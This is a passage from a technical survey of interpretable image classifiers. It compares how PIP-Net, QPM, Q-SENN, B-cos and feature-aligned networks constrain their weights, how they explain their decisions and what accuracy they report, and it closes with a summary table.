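PIP-Net applies the constraint only to its last layer. An ordinary convolutional network, the backbone, first assigns each patch of the image to one of several hundred learned visual parts, called prototypes. Max pooling then records how strongly each prototype is present in the image. Finally, a sparse layer multiplies each presence by a non-negative weight and sums the results to score each class. If a red beak has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for a class, it adds 1.8 to that class's score. When no relevant prototype is present, every score stays near zero and the classifier abstains.

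Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net achieved 84.3% accuracy on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with about four prototypes supporting each predicted class. It reached 85% on a broader set of 158 ImageNet classes, compared with 91% for an ordinary network of the same type.

On test images, the ten patches that best match a prototype showed the same part of a bird 93% of the time on average with a ConvNeXt backbone, but only 65% with a ResNet backbone. Before training on the class labels, the figures were 60% and 29%. The last layer was non-negative in both finished networks, so the sign cannot explain the difference between 65% and 93%. The backbone and its training determine whether a prototype has a clear meaning. How the network computes prototypes from pixels remains unexplained, and that computation can involve any amount of subtraction. The softmax that assigns patches to prototypes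 also lowers the other prototypes' scores at a location when one matches more strongly.

QPM makes the last layer even simpler. It selects 50 of the 2,048 features in a trained ResNet50 and gives each class exactly five, all with a weight of 1. An optimisation program chooses features that correlate with their classes and differ from one another, and the network then adapts its features to this assignment. On CUB, each feature serves 20 species on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues designed this sharing to prevent features from only detecting a single class, a problem they criticise in PIP-Net. An explanation such as "Doberman, because the Doberman feature is active" would be short but would not show how the network recognised the dog.

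The equal weights make classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features, so subtracting one score from the other cancels these exactly and leaves only two head features. If the positive weights varied in size, the shared features would not cancel completely. From this comparison, a reader can correctly predict that the classifier will mistake a Doberman for a Rottweiler when the dog's head is out of view.

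Q-SENN, an earlier method, also uses five of 50 features per class but allows negative weights. It scored 84.7% on CUB and 74.3% on ImageNet, while QPM scored 85.1% and 74.2%. Removing negative weights from the last layer therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy, although the two methods also differ in other ways. As in PIP-Net, the layers before the last one remain uninterpreted. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that individual features may still respond to several unrelated things.

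B-cos networks change the units throughout the network instead. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) summarizes a B-cos unit as one that weakens its response to inputs that do not align with its weights. For any one image, the network then reduces to a single linear calculation, which gives each pixel's contribution to each class. These contributions add up to the decision, but they do not show why another image would lead to a different calculation, or what the intermediate concepts are and how they combine.

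The feature-aligned network that Farvardin and Chapman propose keeps each feature map in the same position from layer to layer and assigns a fixed group of maps to each class. At the end, it averages each group to get the class score. At layer $L$, the maps follow

$$
X_L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{L-1}{L}X_{L-1}+\frac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big),
$$

where $F$ is a block of ordinary convolutions and tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. Multiplying both sides by $L$ shows what happens. Apart from pooling, each layer adds at most 1 to a running total, or subtracts at most 1, and ReLU stops the total from going below zero. If four layers contribute 0.8, 0.9, −1 and −1 at some position, the totals are 0.8, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.

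A reader can watch such maps change gradually. In a picture of a stork, the early maps highlight the grass, and later layers suppress it. Farvardin and Chapman prove that the final average for a class equals the map from Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, but this doesn't show that either map explains the decision well. In their pixel-removal tests, the network's maps did worse than methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image. The maps also don't show how $F$, which can use negative weights, works, so a reader can't tell which pattern suppressed the grass.

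Unlike a fully constrained network, none of these methods guarantees that brightening a pixel never lowers a class score. In PIP-Net and QPM, a stronger prototype or feature can only raise its class's score, but brightening a pixel may weaken that prototype or feature.

| Method | Restriction | Negation | Form of explanation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained convolutional network | All weights non-negative | Only when comparing scores | "And" and "or" over image positions | 98.50% on MNIST |
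| Microbiome network, *Deep in the Bowel* | Few connections, non-negative weights | Through negative inputs | Links from microbes to metabolites | Correlation of 0.74 |
| Bow-tie network, Liu and colleagues | Non-negative weights below the class scores | In the last layer | None, only counts of active units | 92.60% on MNIST |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | Each literal is either in a clause or not | In clauses and votes | Clauses, combined into pictures | 98.5% on MNIST, 86.50% on seven CelebA attributes |
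| Neural disjunctive normal form model | Discrete weights after training | Yes | Logical rules | F1 of 0.971 on mushroom data |
| PIP-Net | Sparse, non-negative last layer | In the backbone | Image parts with scores | 84.3% on CUB, 88.2% on Stanford Cars |
| QPM | Five weights of 1 per class | In the backbone | Five shared features per class | 85.1% on CUB, 91.8% on Stanford Cars, 74.2% on ImageNet |
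| B-cos network | Weaker response to unaligned inputs | Yes | Contribution of each pixel | – |
| Feature-aligned network | Fixed order of maps, averaged at the end | In the convolutions | Maps for each class at every layer | – |
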